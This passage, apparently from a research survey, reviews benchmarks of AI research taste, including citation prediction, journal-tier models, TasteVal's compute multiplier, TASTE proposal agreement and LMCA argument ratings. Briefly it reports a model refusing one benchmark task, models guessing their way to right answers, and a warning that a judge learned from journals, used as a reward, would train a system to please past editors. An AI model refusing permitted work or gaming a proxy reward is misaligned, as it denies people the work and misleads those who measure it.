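This selection can make a poor rule look good. Suppose new methods beat older ones in 80% of published comparisons because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses. A predictor that always chooses the newer method will score 80% on those comparisons. If only 30% of the new ideas on the laboratory's list would beat the existing method, the same predictor will score 30% on that list. Wen and colleagues' check on newer ideas suggests that their system doesn't simply follow this rule, but it may have learned subtler ones with the same weakness.

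Selective publication can create a pattern that doesn't exist among ideas in general. Suppose a laboratory has 400 ideas. Half are exciting, half work, and the two properties are unrelated. Journals publish any idea that has at least one of these properties.

| | Works | Doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Exciting | 100, published | 100, published |
| Dull | 100, published | 100, unpublished |

Half of the exciting papers and all of the dull ones describe ideas that work. A model trained on these papers would learn that dull ideas are more likely to work, even though the laboratory's full list shows no difference between the two kinds. Real journals don't select papers this strictly, but any journal that accepts weaker results when an idea is exciting will bias the data in the same direction.

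The way researchers build the pairs narrows the sample further. Wen and colleagues' filter removes papers whose contribution is an explanation, and the rule against ties removes findings that two methods are equally good. Every remaining pair has a winner, even if neither idea was worth the effort. In the arsenic example, the foundation might learn from such a predictor which of two sensors would sort more wells correctly, but not whether to pay for sensors at all.

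Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 new, unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method. It predicted 21 of the 33 results correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the skill carries over to unselected ideas.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

Those 33 results came from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which followed up an earlier study where experts rated research ideas written by people or by an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers recruited 43 people to carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI agent. Participants chose a topic but not the idea, so they couldn't pick one they believed in. They could change details of the experiments but not the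 core method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the papers from 1 to 10.

| Average rating | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
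| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the work, experts rated the AI's ideas significantly higher than the people's on all four measures. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower, though with so few projects that difference could be chance. The larger fall is much clearer, because the AI's ideas lost significantly more than the people's on every measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence of how experts judge proposals than of how good current models' ideas are.

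Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all if they didn't. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. In six projects, the AI had proposed a large study with human raters, but the participant used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The planned human study had made at least one of these proposals more exciting. Leaving out the six projects didn't change the conclusions.

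Si and colleagues found almost no sign that better-rated proposals turned out better, which matters to a funder choosing between them. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for people's ideas and −0.09 for the AI's. For excitement, the AI's ideas had a correlation of −0.32, so the proposals reviewers found more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores afterwards. These figures come from 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, and both overall correlations are compatible with a true correlation of 0.3. Disagreement between reviewers also weakens any measured correlation. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong link between first impressions and results, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

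Ratings can also change when the idea stays the same. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had scientists rate the same idea repeatedly, and their ratings drifted even though the importance they gave to each criterion stayed stable. Drift alone wouldn't explain why ratings fell so much further for the AI's ideas than for the people's.

### Citations and awards

Ideas that don't aim to improve a benchmark score can be compared by citations instead, which exist for almost every paper and reflect the opinions of the researchers who built on it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, drew 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, from a collection of 2.1 million. They trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in a pair had more citations. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before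 training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without any special training.

Fashion and reputation also attract citations. Tong and colleagues controlled for reputation by testing pairs of papers linked to the same academic, and for fashion by testing pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both tests, so the models had learned more than which names and subjects are popular. But a paper can also collect citations because it offers a convenient dataset or a method that is easy to copy. The same model was right on 86.3% of pairs when the target was online attention instead of citations. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general sense of what the community values, but it could also mean that the model learned what gets noticed.

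Citations take time to accumulate, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few at first. The citation rate over the first year or so is available sooner, but it favours work that others can use immediately, such as a cheaper way to train a model. A difficult result that takes a decade to absorb would look like a failure.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of Time*, used early citations along with several other signals. They gave AI models evidence from before a cutoff date, disconnected them from the internet, and asked about events after it. They call the method "semi-verifiable", because anyone can check the signal but nobody can directly observe the quality it stands for. Their main tasks were:

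- **Citations.** Choose which of four papers from the same 2025 conference would have the most citations by November 2025, only months after the conference.
- **Awards.** Predict which of four tiers a paper reached, from acceptance in a secondary collection to a best-paper award.
- **Shifts of agenda.** Use a professor's papers from 2021 to 2024 to predict their field in 2025, or to pick out a new paper of theirs with the names removed.
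- **Benchmark progress.** Predict the range in which a model's score on a benchmark would fall.

Awards were among the hardest outcomes to predict. On papers from after the cutoff, the accuracy of 11 models ranged from 0% to 33.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four tiers. Ye and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the noise and subjectivity of peer review. An award also depends on the tastes of a small committee. The models could see the authors' names in the award and citation tasks, so a correct answer might reflect the authors' prestige.

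Searching the files helped most with the agenda tasks, where it raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points, compared with about 10 for citations. In these tasks, a professor who repeats last year's project is easier to predict than one who wisely abandons a stale topic, so a high score shows knowledge of researchers' habits and not of which directions are good. Correct answers may also be partly due to luck. An AI judge that reviewed the records of the models' work noted signs of guessing in 43% of the runs that ended in a right answer.

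### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models to predict the standing of the journal that published an article. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its question and theoretical framing, without methods or results. The models then predicted the tier from the pitch. The accuracy of the best model for each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

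In management they also tested journal editors, editorial board members and junior researchers on 120 pitches.

| Judge | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Model trained only on articles from 2015–2020 | 46.7% |
| Majority of editors and board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
| Average junior researcher | 31.7% |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
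| Guessing | 25% |

The editors agreed little about the tiers, although they shared a rough sense of which pitches were better. Gong and colleagues argue that a field's journals combine thousands of unreliable judgments into a fairly consistent ranking, which a model can learn even though no single editor could explain it. That would be why the trained models beat the people whose decisions they learned from.

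The trained models also had the advantage of training on thousands of pitches in exactly the test's format. Some of their skill may come from recognising how articles in top journals are written. When the researchers shortened the pitches and removed much of the theoretical language, the smallest GPT-4.1 model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though the full-sized model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The pitches also left out the methods and results, which partly determine a journal's decision, so no judge could expect to get every tier right.

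A model can also match journals' decisions without recognising good research. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit the journals' known preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. Using such a model to reward an AI system that does research would train the system to write what editors used to prefer. The top journals also became harder to get into over time, so the model trained on older articles rated about 50% more pitches as exceptional than it should have. Every pitch came from a published article, so none of the models was trained on ideas too weak to publish.

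Tong and colleagues then used their citation judge as a reward to train a second model to propose follow-up projects. Three leading AI models preferred its proposals to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the projects, and in Si and colleagues' experiment, judgments made before a project was carried out were a poor guide to its results.

### Choices in the middle of a long task

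After settling on an idea, researchers still make many smaller choices, such as which explanation to test first. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 502 such choices from recordings of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. Some came from pairs of attempts at the same task that ran in parallel until the agents chose different directions, and only one succeeded. The rest came from single attempts in which an agent abandoned one direction and succeeded with another. The model being tested sees the task and the work done before the choice, then chooses between the two directions.

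The recordings show what happened in both directions, so this design avoids a problem that undermines most forecasts about grants. It also includes failures, which published papers mostly leave out. But a good decision can still lead to failure because of a careless later mistake. Pan and colleagues therefore kept a question only if several AI judges, after reading the full record, all agreed on which direction was better. They also dropped questions that all the judges could answer from the wording alone. Only 10.8% of the candidate questions remained. Two people then each reviewed the same 100 questions, with summaries of what had happened next. Even with hindsight, they had no clear preference in 28 of their 200 judgments. In the other 172, their preference matched the recorded answer 170 times.

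These filters favour decisions whose results are easy to measure. A direction counts as better if it passes the tests or improves the score within one attempt, so making the code easier to maintain later doesn't count. The agents also supplied both options, so a model gets no credit for proposing a better third option.

The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly in both orders of the two options 59.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible in the earlier work, but 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the deciding evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Two models produced their longest reasoning on this second kind of question, but letting them reason longer hardly changed their accuracy.

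Training helped more. When Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on these choices, its accuracy on software tasks it had not seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then gave its recommendations as written advice to an agent working on 41 such tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% when all the advice was correct. This is better evidence of practical value than a prediction score alone. However, the researchers had found the decisions in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks. The agent therefore also learned from the advice which choices would matter, which someone starting a new project has to notice without help.

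## Research taste measured as saved computing time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models' research judgment by measuring how much computing time a model needs to get as far as a human expert. The model has to think of an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next, as a working researcher does. In most other tests of research judgment, the model only picks from options that someone else has written.

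They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problems, so it covers only design and interpretation, which they call experimental taste. Their benchmark is easy to confuse with the one in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which scores models on whether they agree with researchers about which proposals are better.

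### Separating ideas from code

TasteVal splits the work between two agents because, if models wrote their own code, one with poor ideas might outscore one with better ideas by being better at programming. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for training AI) and reports the numbers. The Researcher then plans the next experiment.

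Two more AI systems keep the two roles separate. One rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder. The other rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to do next.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in future training data, but they published another task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text, averaged over the languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. The pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Coder would have to use the Zulu text between four and five times. The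 Researcher can then try filtering out spam or giving Zulu a smaller share, and compare the results with the first.

Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing time, with one experiment running at a time, and must finish within 120 hours overall. The Researcher sees a validation score after each experiment that produces something to score. The final result is the score on a separate test set, which the Researcher never sees, so a selection that happens to suit the validation data doesn't improve the final result.

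The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and all six counted, so a model's typical attempt was compared with the best attempt from about three experts. This favours the humans, although Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that these experts may not represent the most experienced researchers.

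### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach a score / model's hours to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If a model uses all 40 hours and ends at a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. They combine the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average to 1. When a model is far from the experts' level, they first compare it with another AI model of a similar generation, then convert the result to the human scale.

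A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip. This differs from getting it in the same time on half as many chips, because a longer run also gives the Researcher more rounds to learn from earlier results.

The table compares some of the models with the experts. The last column is scaled so that a weak starting solution scores 0 and the expert baseline's final solution scores 1, and it does not account for how long the model took.

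| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human attempt per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 means that it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often vary by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but scoring every model and the experts on the other seven hardly changed its result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing time, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

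Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder doesn't seem to have lowered the models' scores. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs in one continuous session, its multiplier was 0.80, close to the 0.84 it got when directing a separate Coder.

Measuring skill by the time needed to reach an equal result also works for people who use AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of people with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure combines help with coding and help with ideas, which TasteVal tries to separate.

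### Efficiency rose faster than final scores

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores showed no such acceleration, doubling every 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8). A statistical test also placed the most likely change in final scores in December 2025, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so a modest acceleration can't be ruled out.

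The two trends can differ this much because scores usually rise quickly at first and slowly later, so a small improvement in the final score can equal many hours of work. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and takes another 20 to reach 1.0. A model that ends at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.1 has a multiplier of 2. Its final score is only 22% higher than the first model's, but its multiplier is four times as high.

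The three-month doubling therefore doesn't mean that AI systems produce results twice as good every three months. Exame adds that a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times better than a researcher at any kind of research. Jaffe and Sherburn say that the multiplier depends on the tasks, the 40-hour budget, the Coder and the skill of the experts, and that changing any of these could also change the trend.

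### How the models used their hours

To find out whether the models had new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn took 540 of the final solutions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature for each one. It sorted them into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the solution follows a published recipe or a standard approach, perhaps with better settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way that nobody had published.
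- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one published component.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component is new.

None of the 540 solutions was invented, and neither were any of the roughly 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient tenth of attempts. Weak attempts produced mostly tuned solutions, while attempts with a multiplier of 0.5 or more produced mostly composed ones.

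The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The models' lack of inventions is therefore poor evidence that they are less inventive than people. More likely, 40 hours on a well-defined task rewards clever combinations of known methods, so TasteVal can't distinguish researchers who can invent from those who can't.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new starting point. It also seldom abandoned an idea halfway, and it bundled several training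 runs into one experiment, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time.

Ignoring noise can lead a researcher to base the next experiments on a change that doesn't help. If random variation in a score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 20 useless changes will appear to gain about 0.9 points on average. Fable 5.1 nevertheless had a multiplier of 1.72, though its interval reaches below 1. This may be partly because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with little scoring noise, where ignoring it does less damage than in messier research. TasteVal also scores the solution and not the Researcher's explanation of it, so a false belief about why something works lowers the score only if it leads to worse experiments later.

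Thinking for longer may partly explain better habits. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. It then commonly wrote down numerical predictions in advance and the conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement.

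### Predicting the result of an experiment

A researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it and use the hours for something less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately on 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. A model read the task, a description of the new experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, then predicted the new experiment's score. Predicting which of two published ideas worked better is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require predicting how much better.

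Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. If the scores had been moving by 0.04 at a time, a prediction that missed by 0.02 had an error of 0.5. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training is partly random. They ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and estimated from the results that this unavoidable error is at least 0.211.

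The best models have an error of around 0.41, which closes about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this floor. If the trend continued, models would not close 90% of the gap until about October 2030. Prediction has improved far more gradually than the compute multiplier, so better prediction alone probably doesn't explain the jump in efficiency since December 2025. In TasteVal, a model that can't predict a result usually has enough compute to test it.

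### Withholding the score

Researchers often have to decide for themselves what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this by rewriting four tasks so that the Researcher had no validation data or scores. The instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it worked.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with it withheld | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
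| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

The multiplier roughly halved for both models when they worked without a score, but with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The experts they were compared to could see the score, and would presumably also have done worse without it.

Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data for testing, and the resulting scores often predicted the real ones poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for an unknown goal is closer to what people usually mean by judgment than tuning a model against a visible score, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it here. But there was still a hidden score to guess, which many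 fuzzy tasks lack, and the instructions gave enough hints that success was not a matter of luck.

### Metric optimisation or taste?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, has objected that this is metric optimisation. Much of the design supports his objection. Each task fixes the problem, the data and the definition of success before the Researcher starts. The published example counts all nine languages equally. A researcher might doubt that equal weighting is the right aim, or that experiments on a model with 33.5 million parameters reveal much about models thousands of times larger. The scoring would give no credit for raising these doubts, even though they could be the most valuable contribution to the project.

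Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this, listing as limitations that TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, that scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and that every task has a clean measure of progress. They attribute the models' gains to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods, and warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

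One reply is that in number-go-up work, the job is to improve a metric. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* gives designing model architectures and training algorithms as examples. In such fields, finding improvements in fewer experiments is a large part of being a good researcher. *Two rules for good research taste*, a researcher's account of the skill, also says that taste shows in daily decisions about what to measure and when to give up on an approach. But the essay distinguishes taste from knowing how to run an empirical project well, and TasteVal rewards both without separating them.

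The skill also involves more than trying many settings. Older models such as o1 typically ran sweeps of settings around their first valid solution, and o1's multiplier was only 0.07. The skill is valuable because computing time is scarce. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, quotes an argument from the scenario *AI 2027* that without better choices of experiments, AI research would run into sharply diminishing returns from limited hardware and slow experiments.

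The reply shows that TasteVal measures something real and useful, and "experimental taste" is a fair name for it. It doesn't show that the multiplier can stand in for research taste as a whole, but people have already begun to use it that way. In *Import AI 476* (2026), Jack Clark presents TasteVal as a sign that AI systems are developing the creative intuitions of good scientists. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the highest-scoring model. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), the benchmark and recent breakthroughs in mathematics led him to move his most likely date for AI that can improve itself from 2028 to 2027. The breakthroughs in mathematics are much better evidence of creativity, since TasteVal found no inventions. TasteVal supports the narrower claim that AI can now run experiments efficiently on problems that people have set up well.

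Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will speed up its own development. This raised the probability that improvements in taste alone would make AI research accelerate without further help from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. One assumption is that the unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the measured part.

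That assumption matters because the value of efficient experiments depends on which problems they address. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours of computing time per problem, and half the problems she chooses are worth solving. She solves a worthwhile one every 80 hours. A model with a multiplier of 2.3 needs about 17.4 hours per problem, but if only a tenth of the problems it chooses are worth solving, it takes 174 hours to solve a worthwhile one. Doubling its multiplier would cut that to 87 hours, still more than the expert's 80.

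## Expert agreement as the standard for arguments and research proposals

TasteVal supplies the problems, so it doesn't test whether a model would choose good ones. Researchers choosing a problem have to compare projects that nobody has carried out, and they may never learn how the rejected ones would have gone. When there will be no outcome to check, evaluators usually fall back on expert agreement, the rate at which independent experts give the same verdict.

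### Agreement about research proposals

Baig and colleagues published TASTE in August 2026 to test whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They built it as follows:

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals. With some questions added by hand and the weak ones discarded, 45 remained.
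2. The same model drafted 80 new proposals for each question. Automatic filters, one of which favoured similarity to the human-written proposals, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Four safety researchers, from a pool of ten, read each question's proposals. Working alone, they scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong.
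4. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and everyone then revised their own scores.
5. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

The last step matters because two people who have just talked may agree out of politeness. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with the other pair on 53% of preferences, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterward, they agreed on 68% of the preferences they held with strong confidence.

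For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that were recorded after the discussions, held with strong confidence, and accompanied by scores at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which produced many more pairs. Because four proposals each appeared in more than 20 pairs, the team limited every proposal to ten. This left 92 pairs.

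Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the final labels. Often neither researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals, so the estimate takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of that pair. They also give a more conventional figure, 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs of proposals that another researcher had scored in full. Without the four most common proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs is about 70%.

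The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the highest score would also average about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored the proposals one at a time. But several other leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%.

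The models also seem to have misunderstood part of the task. Judges were told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but on the 18 pairs that shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points on average.

The comparison gives the researchers an advantage over the models, because only the researchers had discussed the proposals. However, neither group did much work on each proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes to read all 15, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them.

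### What the filter removes

Unreliable verdicts are worth discarding because they can make two sets of proposals look equally good when they aren't. In a separate exercise without discussions or confidence ratings, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so their verdicts may have been mostly noise rather than evidence that the proposals were equally good.

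However, this filter removed about 95% of the researchers' preferences, including nearly all the close calls. After the discussions, the researchers had expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They held 65 of these with strong confidence, and only 19 of the 65 involved a gap of two points or more. A research manager choosing among three decent proposals faces mostly close calls, and the 77% figure is little evidence of how well experts judge them.

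Filtering by confidence also gives confident people more influence. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including 38 from one of them, and four supplied none. The labels that pass the filter also don't always reflect a consensus. In 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with the other researchers' scores went against the label, so a model that agreed with those researchers would lose marks.

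Another option is to keep the disagreements. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews collections of rated arguments and examines 24 that preserve each person's rating. A benchmark built this way could test whether a model can predict how a group of reviewers would divide. If reviewers split evenly over a pair, that split would be the right answer, and the pair could stay in the benchmark without a winner.

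### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
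| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, confusing passages and unclear instructions together caused 37% of the disagreements, and a short conversation can usually clear them up. Different expectations about facts are harder to resolve by talking, but researchers could turn some of them into forecasts and run the experiments that would resolve them.

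When experts disagree because they weigh criteria differently, there may be no way to resolve the disagreement. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model, because it was the simplest first step. Her partner thought it was unoriginal and preferred another proposal. Each understood the other's reason, but neither changed their ranking.

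### Rating an objection instead of a conclusion

Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) uses this agreement to test AI models on questions that have no accessible answer. The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), pairs a short text defending a position with objections to it. Experts rate each objection, which doesn't require them to decide whether the position is true.

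One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two objections look similar:

- The first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, since the premise only reports what somebody believes.
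- The second premise is itself a moral claim, because it implies that whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do, they ought to do. The same experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

The experts could agree on these ratings without agreeing about whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the mistaken objection a rating of 0.9.

Experts rate each objection from 0 to 1 on seven scales. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims the objection targets were false, and strength is how far the objection refutes those claims. The other five scales are correctness, clarity, dead weight (irrelevant material), whether the objection sticks to a single issue, and overall quality.

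Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. Suppose a position says that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower that chance by a third, to 50%, so an objection to X has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection has a strength of 0.6, it refutes 0.2 of the position.

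The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either rating alone. Four experts rated an objection to approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their centrality ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.50 and their strength ratings from 0.55 to 0.94, partly because it was unclear which claim the objection attacked. The products ranged only from 0.21 to 0.34, and the overall ratings from 0.27 to 0.35.

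Rating objections still leaves some hard judgments. If a position depends on God's existence and an objection denies it, the rater has to take a side. Other objections depend on a thought experiment that some people find compelling and others don't. Once all the objections are rated, someone still has to weigh them against the arguments for the position. Carlsmith suspected that much of his disagreement with the superforecasters lay in this weighing.

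### One main rater and an estimated ceiling

By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 positions and 1,461 objections. Cooper and colleagues report that one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of the objections. Others had added roughly 700 ratings, so about half the objections may have only Cooper's rating.

Her ratings reflect more than personal taste, at least by the standards of her colleagues. In the 2025 version of the dataset, Caspar Oesterheld independently rated 209 of the same objections. His ratings differed from her first ratings by a weighted average of 0.139, while GPT-5's, then the best model, differed by 0.208. But Oesterheld helped design the rating system, and experts from another philosophical tradition might disagree with both of them.

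Other researchers have begun to use the ratings as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely they match a single reference rater on 747 objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a model on LMCA's ratings. Because these ratings come with few written reasons, a model trained on them could learn which objections Cooper rates highly without learning why.

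A model could also learn to recognise writing styles. Objections written by AI models are disproportionately weak in the dataset, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could use such clues to score well without following the arguments.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between the consistency tests in ACCoRD and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 out of 100 (95% interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024.

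No model is likely to reach 100. Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Since experts' ratings contain some noise, even an ideal judge would probably reach only about 85. Cooper and colleagues expect a perfect model to score about 100 on the other two parts, so the ceiling for the whole index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

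The ceiling is based on how closely the experts agree, so it allows for their random errors but not for mistakes they share. A model that correctly disagreed with a shared mistake would lose marks. This is less of a problem for DTBench because its questions have definite answers, but DTBench has little room left to measure improvement, since Fable 5 already answers 98% of them correctly.

### Comparing proposals with later papers

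A few experts may have unusual tastes, but the papers a research community publishes show what the community as a whole prefers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models the literature up to the end of 2025 from four research areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with over 11,000 papers that the same communities published between January and August 2026.

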